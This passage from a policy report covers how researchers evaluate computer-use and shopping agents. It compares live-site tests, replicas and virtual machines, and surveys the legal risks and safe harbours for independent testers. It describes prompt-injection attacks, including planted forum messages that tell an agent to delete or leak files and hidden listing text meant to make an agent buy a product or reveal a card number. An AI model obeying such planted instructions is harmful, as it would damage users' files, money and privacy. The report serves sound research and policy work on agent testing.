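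These figures are only a rough guide to how often sites block AI agents, because the browsers ran from a German data centre, followed fixed scripts and never went beyond the home page. An agent might be blocked less often if it ran in a customer's own browser, and more often if it logged in and tried to pay.

Researchers rarely report what they lose this way. Gundelach and colleagues surveyed 81 security, privacy and web-measurement papers that relied on automated browsers, and 83% did not discuss blocking. Studies of agents can also lose much of their test set. *SkillWeaver* (2025) used only four of the 136 websites and 57 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web. It kept only websites that its automation tool could reach and that had at least eight tasks, partly to save money.

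### Building a replica

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on its own shop, discussion forum, code-hosting service and store-management system, built with open-source software and data sampled from real sites. The software's licences allow this, so Amazon and Reddit had no say in whether the agents could run. The paper avoided live websites because CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes made it hard to compare agents fairly. The best agent in 2023, based on GPT-4, completed 14% of the 812 tasks, compared with 78% for people.

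*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) instead imitates 11 particular websites, with 112 tasks. The copies have altered names, such as Omnizon for Amazon, Udriver for Uber and NetworkIn for LinkedIn, according to *WAREX* (2025), a study that used them. The new names presumably reduce the risk of a trademark complaint, especially since anyone can visit the copies online. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* results page shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 later succeeded in about 75% of attempts.

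With help from AI coding agents, the 57 people behind WebHarbor built working copies of 153 websites in about five months. This weakens a 2025 objection from Xue and colleagues, who thought replicas would always cover few websites because modern sites are so hard to copy. A coding agent explores the real site in a browser, then writes a copy with its own pages, accounts and database. It attempts each planned task and adds whatever is missing. Human reviewers then compare the copy with the original. Almost a third of the 3,518 tasks require the agent being tested to log in, which tests on live sites seldom do.

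A replica keeps the agent off the owner's servers during the test, but the builder may have visited them beforehand with an automated browser and downloaded images. Terms that ban scraping could apply to that visit, and copyright and trademark law could apply to the copy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designs, trademarks and images may belong to others, and leave it to researchers to respect those rights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mage-VL-Cowork* how they copied logos, icons and page layouts from the sites they imitated, and used web archives when they couldn't easily reach the live site. Blocking access therefore may not stop someone from building a replica, although the owner could still object to its publication.

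Outsiders can copy only what a browser shows them. *WebAnything* (2026), which describes a system that rebuilds websites automatically, identifies the lack of access to a site's back end as a central difficulty. Someone building a replica of the online grocer can copy its product pages but has to guess how it checks for fraud or responds to a suspicious order.

### Do agents do better on replicas?

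They seem to. Wang and colleagues compared four agents' scores on WebVoyager, an older test that uses 15 live websites, with their scores on replicas of the same sites:

| Model behind the agent | Live sites (%) | Replicas (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |

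The four agents ranked in the same order on the replicas as in live testing, so replicas may be good enough for choosing between agents. But four agents are a small sample, and the gap between replica and live scores varies too much to predict a live score by subtracting a fixed number of points from the replica score.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to outdated content and access restrictions on the live sites. Blocking probably explains less of it than they suggest, because the live score for Qwen3-VL-4B also appears among their main results, which exclude attempts that a CAPTCHA spoiled. Simpler pages or easier tasks could account for some of the gap.

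Training results are better evidence that replicas resemble real websites. Wang and colleagues trained a small model entirely on their replicas, and it scored 81.2% on the live WebVoyager sites, compared with 74.1% for a model that had the same starting point but trained on live websites. The first model evidently learned skills on the replicas that agents need on real sites.

All of this concerns whether agents finish their tasks. Their resistance to prompt injection might not carry over from replicas to real sites in the same way, because it could depend on the clutter around the hostile text, which a replica may leave out. *WebForge* (2026) describes adding pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to generated websites to make them less tidy. In *Introducing REAL Bench*, AGI Inc is confident that agents which succeed on REAL's replicas should manage the real sites too, but Wang and colleagues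 warn that a strong score on their own replicas doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on live websites.

Replicas are also getting too easy for the best models. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of WebHarbor's 306 test tasks according to scripted checks, and 95% according to an AI judge. Some researchers have started running older tests designed for live websites on replicas instead. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a platform for training and testing agents, runs WebVoyager on WebHarbor's replicas, so readers can no longer assume that a WebVoyager score comes from live websites.

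### Real software on the tester's own computers

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced 369 tasks in real operating systems, using programs such as web browsers, office software and email. Most of the tasks run on Ubuntu, a free version of Linux, with open-source programs such as LibreOffice that no owner can stop a tester from using. In 2024 the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%.

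Even these tests partly depend on websites. OSWorld's maintainers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Some tasks had stopped working because live sites had changed or begun to block automated visitors. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced longer tasks, and CUA-Lite includes OSWorld 2.1, which has 108 of these longer tasks.

Testing on Windows requires a licensed copy. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) offers 154 tasks in real Windows 11 systems, which testers can run in parallel on Microsoft's cloud. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), each task starts from a saved state of the virtual machine, and a script checks the final state to decide whether the agent succeeded. Microsoft's researchers built the test, and its Windows engineers contributed tasks. Microsoft has also made testing easier for outsiders by offering a 90-day evaluation copy of Windows that they can use.

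Testing on a Mac is harder to scale up, because Apple's licence limits how many virtual copies of macOS each computer can run. macOSWorld (2025) has 202 tasks. *MMSkills* (2026) used 143 test cases from it and sorts them into file management, media, productivity, system settings and built-in apps. *MacAgentBench* (2026) lets agents type commands as well as click, and they can finish many tasks without the graphical interface. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) therefore reports separately on 28 tasks that require it. An agent using GPT-5.4 completed 25 of them.

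A virtual machine also makes it easier to notice damage. For *LegacyWorld* (2026), researchers started each run in a fresh copy of Windows and recorded the relevant data before and after. They could then see what an agent had changed when it failed, and undo it all before the next run. A tester can't do this with the grocer's website, because she can't install the grocer's servers.

### Tests of attacks and manipulation

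Prompt-injection tests usually take place in isolated environments. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) combines OSWorld's virtual machine with web platforms that are cut off from the internet, which lets testers carry out attacks they could not responsibly try on a real forum. For example, they can plant a message on a copy of a forum instructing the agent to delete or leak files on the virtual machine, and a program checks whether it did. The test has 864 attack cases. Attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% of the time against Operator, both of which are now old products.

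*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a mock marketplace for studying what agents choose. An agent searches the shop, reads the listings and buys something. Between runs, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to see which changes affected the choice. The agents favoured products in the top row and tended to avoid those labelled as sponsored. Sellers could exploit such tendencies without injecting instructions.

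### Which problems would consent solve?

Testers would still have good reasons to use replicas even if every owner agreed to admit test agents. In that case, the terms against automation would no longer matter, owners could switch off their CAPTCHAs and blocks for testers, and replica builders could copy logos and layouts without worrying about copyright.

Safety is the most important consideration. The grocer can consent to an attack on its own website, but it can't consent for customers whose agents might read the planted text. Test orders could also occupy real staff and use up stock. ClawBench prevents most of these problems by intercepting the final request, but this works only for tasks whose harmful effects depend on that one request, and the benchmark excludes all others.

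Repeatability is another reason to test on replicas. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a test of tedious work such as collecting data from many pages, uses them because product listings and review counts on live sites keep changing. An answer that is correct in March may be wrong in April, even if the site's owner welcomes the test. Testers can also reset a replica to exactly the same state in seconds, while a live account keeps its order history.

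Finally, researchers need control over what the agent sees. Few shops would let them shuffle prices at random, as the mock marketplace does. An owner could meet many of these needs by giving testers a private test version of its website. This version would probably match the real site more closely than an outsider's copy, but the owner would decide what the testers saw.

So the law is only one reason testers use replicas. Owners' rules and blocks do more damage by stopping testers from checking their replica results against the real websites than by pushing them to use replicas.

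### What 30 missing tests do to a result

Suppose a tester plans 100 attack tests of an agent, one on each of 100 live websites. For each test, she inserts a hostile instruction into the page as it reaches her browser, so no other visitor sees it. Thirty of the websites exclude the agent. On the other 70, the agent obeys the instruction seven times, and she reports a failure rate of 10%.

That is correct for the 70 websites, but she wanted to learn about 100. The agent would have failed 7% of the 100 tests if it had resisted all 30 missing attacks, and 37% if it had fallen for all of them. Her results are compatible with any whole percentage in that range. The range is 30 points wide because 30% of the tests are missing, and it would be just as wide however many of the 70 the agent had failed.

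Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Seven failures in 70 tests are consistent with a failure rate of about 5% to 19% on similar websites. Testing more websites would reduce this error, but the 30-point gap would remain if 30% of the new ones also excluded the agent.

The tester can't safely assume that her 10% also applies to the missing websites. Gundelach and colleagues found that blocking depends heavily on which security company a website uses, so it's doubtful that the missing websites resemble the rest. Websites with strong protection might be better at removing hostile text, or they might have complicated checkouts in which an agent is easier to mislead, and the 70 results can't show which.

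For some purposes the missing websites don't matter. An agent that can't enter a bank's website can't lose its user's money there, so 10% is a fair estimate for the websites that currently admit it. But a user's agent may get into websites that blocked the tester's agent, for instance because it runs in a browser at home. An owner may also start admitting agents, as Amazon might if it reaches a deal with Meta.

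The surest way to narrow the range is to get access to the missing websites. If 20 of the 30 owners admitted the agent and it failed four of those tests, the tester would have 11 known failures and ten missing tests, so the failure rate would lie between 11% and 21%. If she could test only a few of the 30, she would learn more about the rest by choosing them at random than by relying on volunteers, because owners who expect good results may be more willing to agree.

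Testing the agent on replicas of the 30 websites would give her an estimate but no firm limits. If the agent failed on six of the replicas, her best estimate of the failure rate across all 100 websites would be 13%, but the live results alone would still be consistent with any rate from 7% to 37%. She could make the estimate more credible by also building replicas of some of the 70 and checking whether the agent failed on the same websites as in the live tests.

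She should in any case publish the number of tests she planned, the number that websites blocked and the number the agent failed, so that readers can work out the range themselves.

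## What legal risks does an independent tester run?

A researcher who tests a shopping agent on a real marketplace is much more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit or prosecution. Her risk grows if the test could affect other customers. She has to satisfy both the marketplace's owner and the agent's developer, since either can end the project by closing an account.

### A test on a real marketplace

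Suppose a team at a Californian university wants to know whether misleading text in product listings can steer a shopping agent. The marketplace is Amazon. The agent comes from another company and, like Comet, works in the team's own browser. The team is considering two designs:

- A read-only test. The agent chooses among listings that are already on the site, some of them misleading, and the team stops it before it pays.
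- A planted-text test. The team registers as a seller and posts its own listing, with wording meant to sway the agent.

The planted-text test is much riskier, but it would give clearer results, because the team could change one phrase at a time and see whether the agent's choice changed.

| Step | Whose permission? | Main legal issues | Chance of action | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts | Amazon's and the agent developer's | Contract | Low | Closed account |
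| Running the agent | Amazon's and the agent developer's | Contract; the CFAA after a personal warning | Moderate | Blocked agent, closed accounts |
| Posting a test listing | Amazon's, but it can't consent for other shoppers | Contract, consumer law, possibly the CFAA | High if Amazon notices | Suspended seller account, withheld money |
| Recording the results | Amazon's | Contract, copyright | Low | Demand to delete the data |
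| Publishing | Usually nobody's | Contract, defamation | Low | Legal costs |

The chances are rough judgements, because there is no public count of how often shops or AI developers act against researchers.

### Opening the accounts

A researcher who opens a shopper account accepts Amazon's *Conditions of Use* for herself and for "others who use any Amazon Service under your account", so she can commit the whole team to them. The conditions now require disputes to go to arbitration, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. An arbitrator's decision would not set a precedent for other researchers.

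The team has little reason to hide its identity in the read-only test. Invented customer profiles would help it test whether the agent treats some shoppers differently. The judge in *Sandvig* did not think false details in a profile made access unauthorized, but Amazon could still close the account. A false name on a seller account is riskier, because customers would be paying a business that doesn't exist.

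### Running the agent

The read-only test breaks Amazon's terms almost immediately, because they allow only personal, non-commercial use and exclude agents that don't identify themselves or that Amazon has told to stay away. ConductAtlas notes that Amazon can close the accounts of users who give such agents access.

A lawsuit seems unlikely at this stage, since a few hundred page views would cost Amazon almost nothing. Online-Mind2Web and ClawBench each ran agents on more than 100 live websites, and neither appears to have led to a lawsuit against the researchers. Amazon is more likely to block the agent, as it blocked Muse.

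The team would face greater legal risk if it then changed the agent's settings to get past the block. That might be circumvention under section 1201, and using somebody else's agent might not be a defense, since Reddit's claim against Perplexity survived even though SerpApi had supplied the tool.

### When the researcher is the user

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet protects agent developers better than it protects the people who test their agents. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, held that "the user" accesses Amazon's computers. In this test, the user is the researcher. If Amazon sued her under the CFAA, she could hardly deny accessing its computers, because she instructed the agent and recorded what it did.

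An independent tester who specialises in shopping agents would have the same defence as any other customer with an open Amazon account, unless Amazon had written to her personally to end her permission. Amazon's letters to Perplexity were not addressed to her, although she has probably read about them.

Amazon might find it easier to show the required $5,000 of loss against a research team than against one shopper. In Perplexity's case, the trial judge counted the hours that Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. The appeals court didn't decide whether those hours count. If they do, and an hour of an employee's time costs Amazon $100, 50 hours spent building tools to detect and block the team's agent would be enough.

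Smith was reluctant to make Comet's users criminals, which is somewhat reassuring for an independent tester. But he was explaining why Amazon's theory about Perplexity went too far, and no user was a defendant. A research team also looks less like an ordinary shopper, because it has read the terms and has the agent repeat the same task hundreds of times.

Prosecution is still unlikely. A British team would face slightly more risk, because the UK offence might cover someone who knowingly ignores a shop's ban on agents.

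### Posting a test listing

The planted-text test also falls under Amazon's rules for sellers. Amazon's *Selling Policies and Seller Code of Conduct* requires sellers to give accurate information to Amazon and its customers "at all times", and not to misuse Amazon's features. A deliberately misleading listing plainly breaks the rule on accuracy. Amazon's *Product detail page rules* also forbid HTML, JavaScript and other code in listings, apart from line breaks, so the team couldn't use code to hide an instruction from human shoppers. The team could test truthful wording that happens to influence language models, but it wouldn't learn how the agent responds to lies.

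The risk to other customers is the bigger problem. If 200 people open the listing and 2% of them are using an agent, four strangers' agents will read the text, and one of them might buy the product. The team would then have taken a stranger's money based on a false description, which consumer law generally forbids. A prompt refund would help show that the researchers never meant to cheat anyone, but a customer who needed the product that week would still be without it.

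A hidden instruction, such as text telling any agent that reads it to put the product in the basket, could cause more serious legal trouble than a false description. The CFAA separately punishes anyone who knowingly sends information or commands to a computer and thereby intentionally damages it without authorization. Damage includes impairing the integrity of a program. No court appears to have decided whether this covers text that hijacks an agent, and most university lawyers would probably be reluctant to let their client risk being the first case.

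Amazon could waive its own rules for the team, but it couldn't consent on behalf of those four strangers. The university's ethics board would probably want to review the plan too.

Making the listing less dangerous to shoppers also tends to make it less useful as a test. Pricing a phone cable at $500 would keep people from buying it, but it would also make the agent less likely to choose it. The better solution is for the team to change the text of an existing listing in its own browser, where nobody else sees the change and no seller account is needed. The only thing the team couldn't learn this way is whether Amazon's own checks would have caught the listing.

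If Amazon caught the tester, it would probably suspend the tester's seller account. Under Amazon's *Funds Withholding Policy*, a seller who isn't reinstated can ask for its money 90 days after the suspension. Amazon then investigates separately and may demand documents about the seller's identity and where the products came from. A research team would have little money at stake, but it would have to explain itself to Amazon.

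### Recording and publishing

Amazon's terms for shoppers do not permit collecting product listings and prices, which the team does each time it saves a screenshot. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* (2026) explains that, since 4 March 2026, the agreement for sellers has also prohibited data mining and using Amazon's materials to train or improve AI models. This could cause difficulties if the team gave its recordings to the agent's developer for training the agent to resist misleading text.

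The screenshots also copy other people's photographs, though research that doesn't compete with the photographers has a good claim to fair use. A demand to delete the recordings would worry the researchers more. An injunction that the Ninth Circuit later vacated required Perplexity to delete customer data, and hiQ had to destroy the profiles it had collected. Deletion would harm the researchers more than a company, because nobody could then check their findings.

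A team can usually publish its results without permission, unless it has agreed to a clause that restricts publication. An accurate report isn't defamatory. But Amazon can learn from it who ran the test and how, and may then take action over what the team did before publishing. The careful records that make a study repeatable are also good evidence that the team broke Amazon's terms.

### What the agent's developer allows

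The terms set by the agent's developer can also restrict testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. The terms for popular systems prohibited many methods that safety testers use, such as jailbreaks, and allowed the companies to close the accounts of people who used those methods.

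None of the seven companies fully protected researchers who broke these rules in good faith. Four offered partial protection, mostly for conventional security work, and OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

A researcher who lost an account might not find out why. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and Longpre and colleagues found signs of an appeals process only at Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI.

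The review dates from March 2024 and concerns chatbots and image generators more than agents. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. But the brief is weak evidence that this was still true in 2025, because six of the same researchers wrote it and based it on the same review.

Later terms kept the main restriction. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 banned users from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited jailbreaks and prompt injection intended to produce harmful output, unless Anthropic had authorised them in advance. Both companies could suspend accounts for violations.

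The read-only test would probably comply with rules like these, since the agent is only shopping. A misleading product description doesn't obviously bypass a safety measure. But a hidden instruction to reveal the user's card number is almost certainly an attempt to bypass one, so the team should get the developer's agreement first. The developer's rules are therefore strictest for the attacks that users most need someone to test.

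Losing the account could also interrupt other projects that depend on the same company's models. This is one reason researchers like models they can download. Longpre and colleagues report that much safety testing focused on Meta's Llama models, which people could run on their own computers without needing an account that Meta could close.

### Which companies have acted against researchers?

In one of the best-documented disputes, Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook using a browser extension that volunteers installed to copy the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. Edelson said this also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project for data.

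Facebook disrupted the researchers' work without suing them, by closing their accounts. It said it was protecting privacy, as its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. Samuel Levine, a commission official, replied in a letter that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Karr and colleagues cite the researchers' work as an example of outsiders finding problems that platforms had failed to correct.

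In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped posts to study hate speech on the platform. Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* describes X's claims that the scraping broke its terms of service and that the group's reports had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. X also sued under the CFAA, because CCDH had used another organisation's login to a service that analyses posts.

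In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, Breyer (2024) dismissed the whole case. He concluded that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published. He held that X could not use a contract claim to recover money it lost because advertisers had read the reports, and that the cost of X's internal investigation was not the kind of technological harm that counts as loss under the CFAA. The second ruling would help the marketplace team if Amazon tried to count its employees' hours as loss.

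X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, while another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. The court had not ruled by early December. A decision for CCDH would make it harder for Amazon to sue over the effects of an accurate report, but Amazon could still close the team's accounts. CCDH has had to defend itself for more than three years, which a small laboratory might not be able to afford.

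AI developers have mostly acted against independent testers by suspending their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI, with Midjourney responsible for the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. In one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was studying whether its image generator copied existing works. It gave no refunds, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

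OpenAI has also accused an outside tester of hacking. After the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked its products to produce the evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a large claim, so the accusation is weak evidence of how it would treat a university.

### How many researchers does the risk deter?

Security researchers' fear of legal action is easier to document than its effects on their work. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises on copyright exemptions, organised a survey of security researchers, published in 2016. Of 414 respondents, 60% gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally disclosed flaws in some coordinated way. Respondents volunteered, so the survey has no meaningful response rate,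 and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

A 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research found 30 cancelled studies of X, 47 stalled ones and 27 whose researchers had switched to other platforms, according to a Reuters report that Karr and colleagues cite. Most respondents feared that X would sue them. But X had also begun charging high prices for data that academics used to get free, which could explain many of the cancellations. The survey doesn't show how many studies would have continued if price had been the only problem.

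The evidence about AI researchers is weaker still. Stanford HAI notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a 2024 open letter calling for legal protection, but the signatures don't show how many people declined to sign or how many had changed their plans. Longpre and colleagues based their account of deterrence on informal conversations among themselves and with their colleagues. They call this an imperfect sample because it leaves out people who had decided against safety research. Their account could understate the problem for that reason, but they were also campaigning for a policy change and had reason to emphasise it.

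They thought that uncertainty might push researchers towards milder, text-only attacks and away from testing how models use tools. This applies directly to agents, because a computer-use agent is a model with a browser or a whole computer as its tool.

None of these disputes or surveys was about a computer-use agent. CCDH used a scraper, the New York University team used a browser extension, and Amazon has directed its complaints about agents at two companies, Perplexity and Meta. As of December 2026, no researcher appears to have faced a public legal threat for testing a computer-use agent. Owners may be tolerating small tests, or too few outsiders may be attacking agents on live shops to have caused a dispute. Finding out which would require asking researchers what live tests they planned but abandoned, and why.

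## What protects a tester who acts in good faith?

No single protection covers a researcher who tests one company's agent on another company's website. Her strongest legal right is to collect public data from the largest platforms in the EU. Most other protections are for security research, the search for flaws an attacker could exploit. Several are safe harbours, which are promises or rules that protect good-faith testers who meet stated conditions from lawsuits or account suspension.

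| Protection | Whom it restrains | Research it covers | Does it help test an agent on someone else's platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(12) | The largest online platforms | Research on systemic risks, using public data | Yes, for reading public pages |
| Belgian law on ethical hacking | Prosecutors | Looking for security flaws | Doubtful if the flaw is in the agent |
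| US Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors | Good-faith security research | Perhaps, for attacks such as prompt injection |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | AI developers that signed it | Tests of the most serious risks from their models | No |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Companies that adopt it | Research on their own AI systems | No |

### The EU's right to study public data

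The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a separate law from the Digital Markets Act. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon's shop. Article 40(12) requires them to give qualifying researchers access, without undue delay, to data that is already public on the platform.

A researcher qualifies if she is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. She may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. She doesn't have to live in the EU or belong to a university, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

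On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, €40 million of it for failing to give researchers access to data. X had accepted only 4.7% of their applications in May 2024. Its terms also banned scraping without written consent, and *Commission Decision* (2025) rejected that ban as applied to qualifying researchers. A contract can't make a researcher liable for collecting data that the law already entitles her to.

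X replied that it would have given permission to researchers who asked. The Commission held that having to ask first was itself an undue delay. X's terms didn't tell researchers how to ask, so the fact that it had received no such requests is only weak evidence that few people wanted to scrape.

The Commission also explained that X's official data channel was no substitute for scraping, because researchers sometimes need to probe a platform's recommendation and advertising systems by "observing how they react to specific stimuli". Agent testers do something similar when they change a page and watch what the agent does.

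On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to change its terms and gave X six months to carry it out. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient overall, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that the plan only removes a contractual ban, so X could still block researchers' scrapers. The Commission's decision allows technical checks to catch people who don't qualify. If X blocked a researcher's scraper, she would have to show X that she is eligible before it readmitted her.

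### Does that right cover a shopping agent?

It covers part of the read-only marketplace test. A European team could argue that its agent is an automated way to read Amazon's public listings, and that misleading listings are a systemic risk to consumers. The Commission interprets the purpose requirement generously and accepts research on how people misuse a platform as well as on its design. The argument would be weaker if the team mainly wanted to rank several companies' agents.

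The right does not cover a customer's order history or a checkout, and it does not permit anyone to post a false listing. It is unclear whether it covers pages that anyone can see after opening a free account because, as Bekavac and Palmieri note, the DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible".

The decision formally binds only X, but it matters to other platforms because the Commission has opened cases about the same duty against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the marketplaces AliExpress and Temu. An ordinary online grocer is too small for the duty to apply.

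### National laws for security researchers

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for good-faith research. In May 2026 the government announced that its National Security Bill would amend the Act. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for such a defence, called this a turning point.

People briefed on the plans told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with an accreditation held by about 300 people, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce. They would also have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before they could confirm it was real.

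A test of a shopping agent would probably not qualify for the proposed defence, because it isn't scanning. Researchers would also have to carry out their tests personally, and the government had not said whether work done by an AI system would count. No such defence appears to have become law by early December 2026.

Belgium gives testers more protection. Since February 2023, its law has let people look for vulnerabilities without the system owner's consent, provided they intend no harm and do no more than necessary. They must also promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's agreement before publishing. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025. In the Netherlands, researchers rely on guidelines for prosecutors.

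These rules suit someone looking for a security flaw in a shop's website, but they are poorly suited to a test in which the website works as intended and the agent fails. They also don't prevent the shop from closing the tester's account.

### When American prosecutors hold back

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Section *9-48.000* of its manual defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must design the work to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to protect that type of device or service, or the people who use it.

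The manual also helps testers who need to invent customers. Prosecutors won't treat creating a fictional account on a housing or hiring website as a crime just because the site's terms forbid it. But once a researcher has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter, the Department considers her access unauthorized. Prosecutors should still decline the case if she was doing good-faith security research.

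The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so Amazon can still sue her, and state prosecutors can still charge her under state computer-crime laws such as California's. The Department can also change the policy, and defendants can't enforce it in court.

It is unclear how much AI testing counts as security research. Testing for prompt injection probably does, since an attacker can use it to take over an agent. A study of whether an agent shows worse offers to customers with foreign names probably doesn't, because it doesn't involve breaking into anything. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, had asked the Department for guidance on AI before writing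 its own terms.

Even a prompt-injection test fits the definition awkwardly, because the researcher accesses the shop's computer but the flaw is in the agent. The test arguably still qualifies, since the definition doesn't require the flaw to be in that computer, and safer agents would protect the shop's customers. No court appears to have considered the question.

### What AI regulation offers outside evaluators

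The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains something close to a safe harbour. AI developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have independent evaluators test those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

After release, the developers also agree to give enough outside evaluators free access to their models. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, in court or by technical means, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting users' data and reporting flaws responsibly.

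Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Amazon's signature covers tests of its own models, so Amazon can still exclude someone who tests another company's agent in its shop. The code is also mainly about severe risks, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks or escapes human control, and an agent buying the wrong item would not qualify.

Governments have separate ways to get access to models. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rely mainly on agreements with developers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have said government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities in models the companies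 provided. But no shop has to admit an agent just because a government has access to the underlying model.

California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but none protects outside testers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by the research-protection project Disclose.io, found no safe harbour in these laws or in six other bills.

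Disclose.io worries that the laws could even make testing harder, because a developer that must guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking. It calls this an inference and says that developers were already refusing such requests. Connecticut's law is the most careful. It defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, which gives developers a reason to ask whether a tester has permission.

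### What AI developers have promised

In July 2023 several leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Stanford HAI later described their follow-through as uneven.

The proposal that Longpre and colleagues made in 2024 was more specific. They asked developers to make two promises, which they summarised for the Knight First Amendment Institute:

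- A legal safe harbour. The developer won't sue over good-faith research that follows its policy for reporting vulnerabilities.
- A technical safe harbour. The developer won't suspend the researcher's account or otherwise block the work.

Both promises would cover any behaviour that the developer's own terms prohibit, so they would protect tests for bias and harmful advice as well as security flaws.

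The technical promise is harder to keep, because an honest tester and an attacker may send a model the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent third parties help vet researchers in advance, or at least help review disputed suspensions. They argued that suspensions mostly discourage honest researchers, who then can't study the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

In 2025, many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, about reporting the flaws that testers find. They proposed standard report forms, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. A shared system would be especially useful for agents, because an attack on one agent might work on others that use the same model, and the shop whose pages carried the attack would also want to know.

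In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced standard safe-harbour terms for AI research. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith research on its AI as authorized, not to take legal action, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorized work.

The terms cover unintended outputs and attempts to bypass safeguards, which the Justice Department's policy may leave out. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, adds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

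It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the AI terms. Anthropic and Uber are HackerOne customers, but customers have to switch on the AI safe harbour. HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default for new programmes.

Some companies have made their own promises to testers. As of 2024, Cohere allowed researchers to deliberately attack its models if they reported flaws properly, but it gave no explicit legal guarantee. In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, Anthropic defines good-faith research as looking for reportable vulnerabilities and asks researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. A tester who wants to know how often an agent fails can't follow that rule, because measuring a failure rate requires many attempts after the first successful attack. OpenAI selects and pays outside testers,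 some for as little as five to ten hours of work a year, but they look where OpenAI asks, so the programme doesn't replace independent evaluation.

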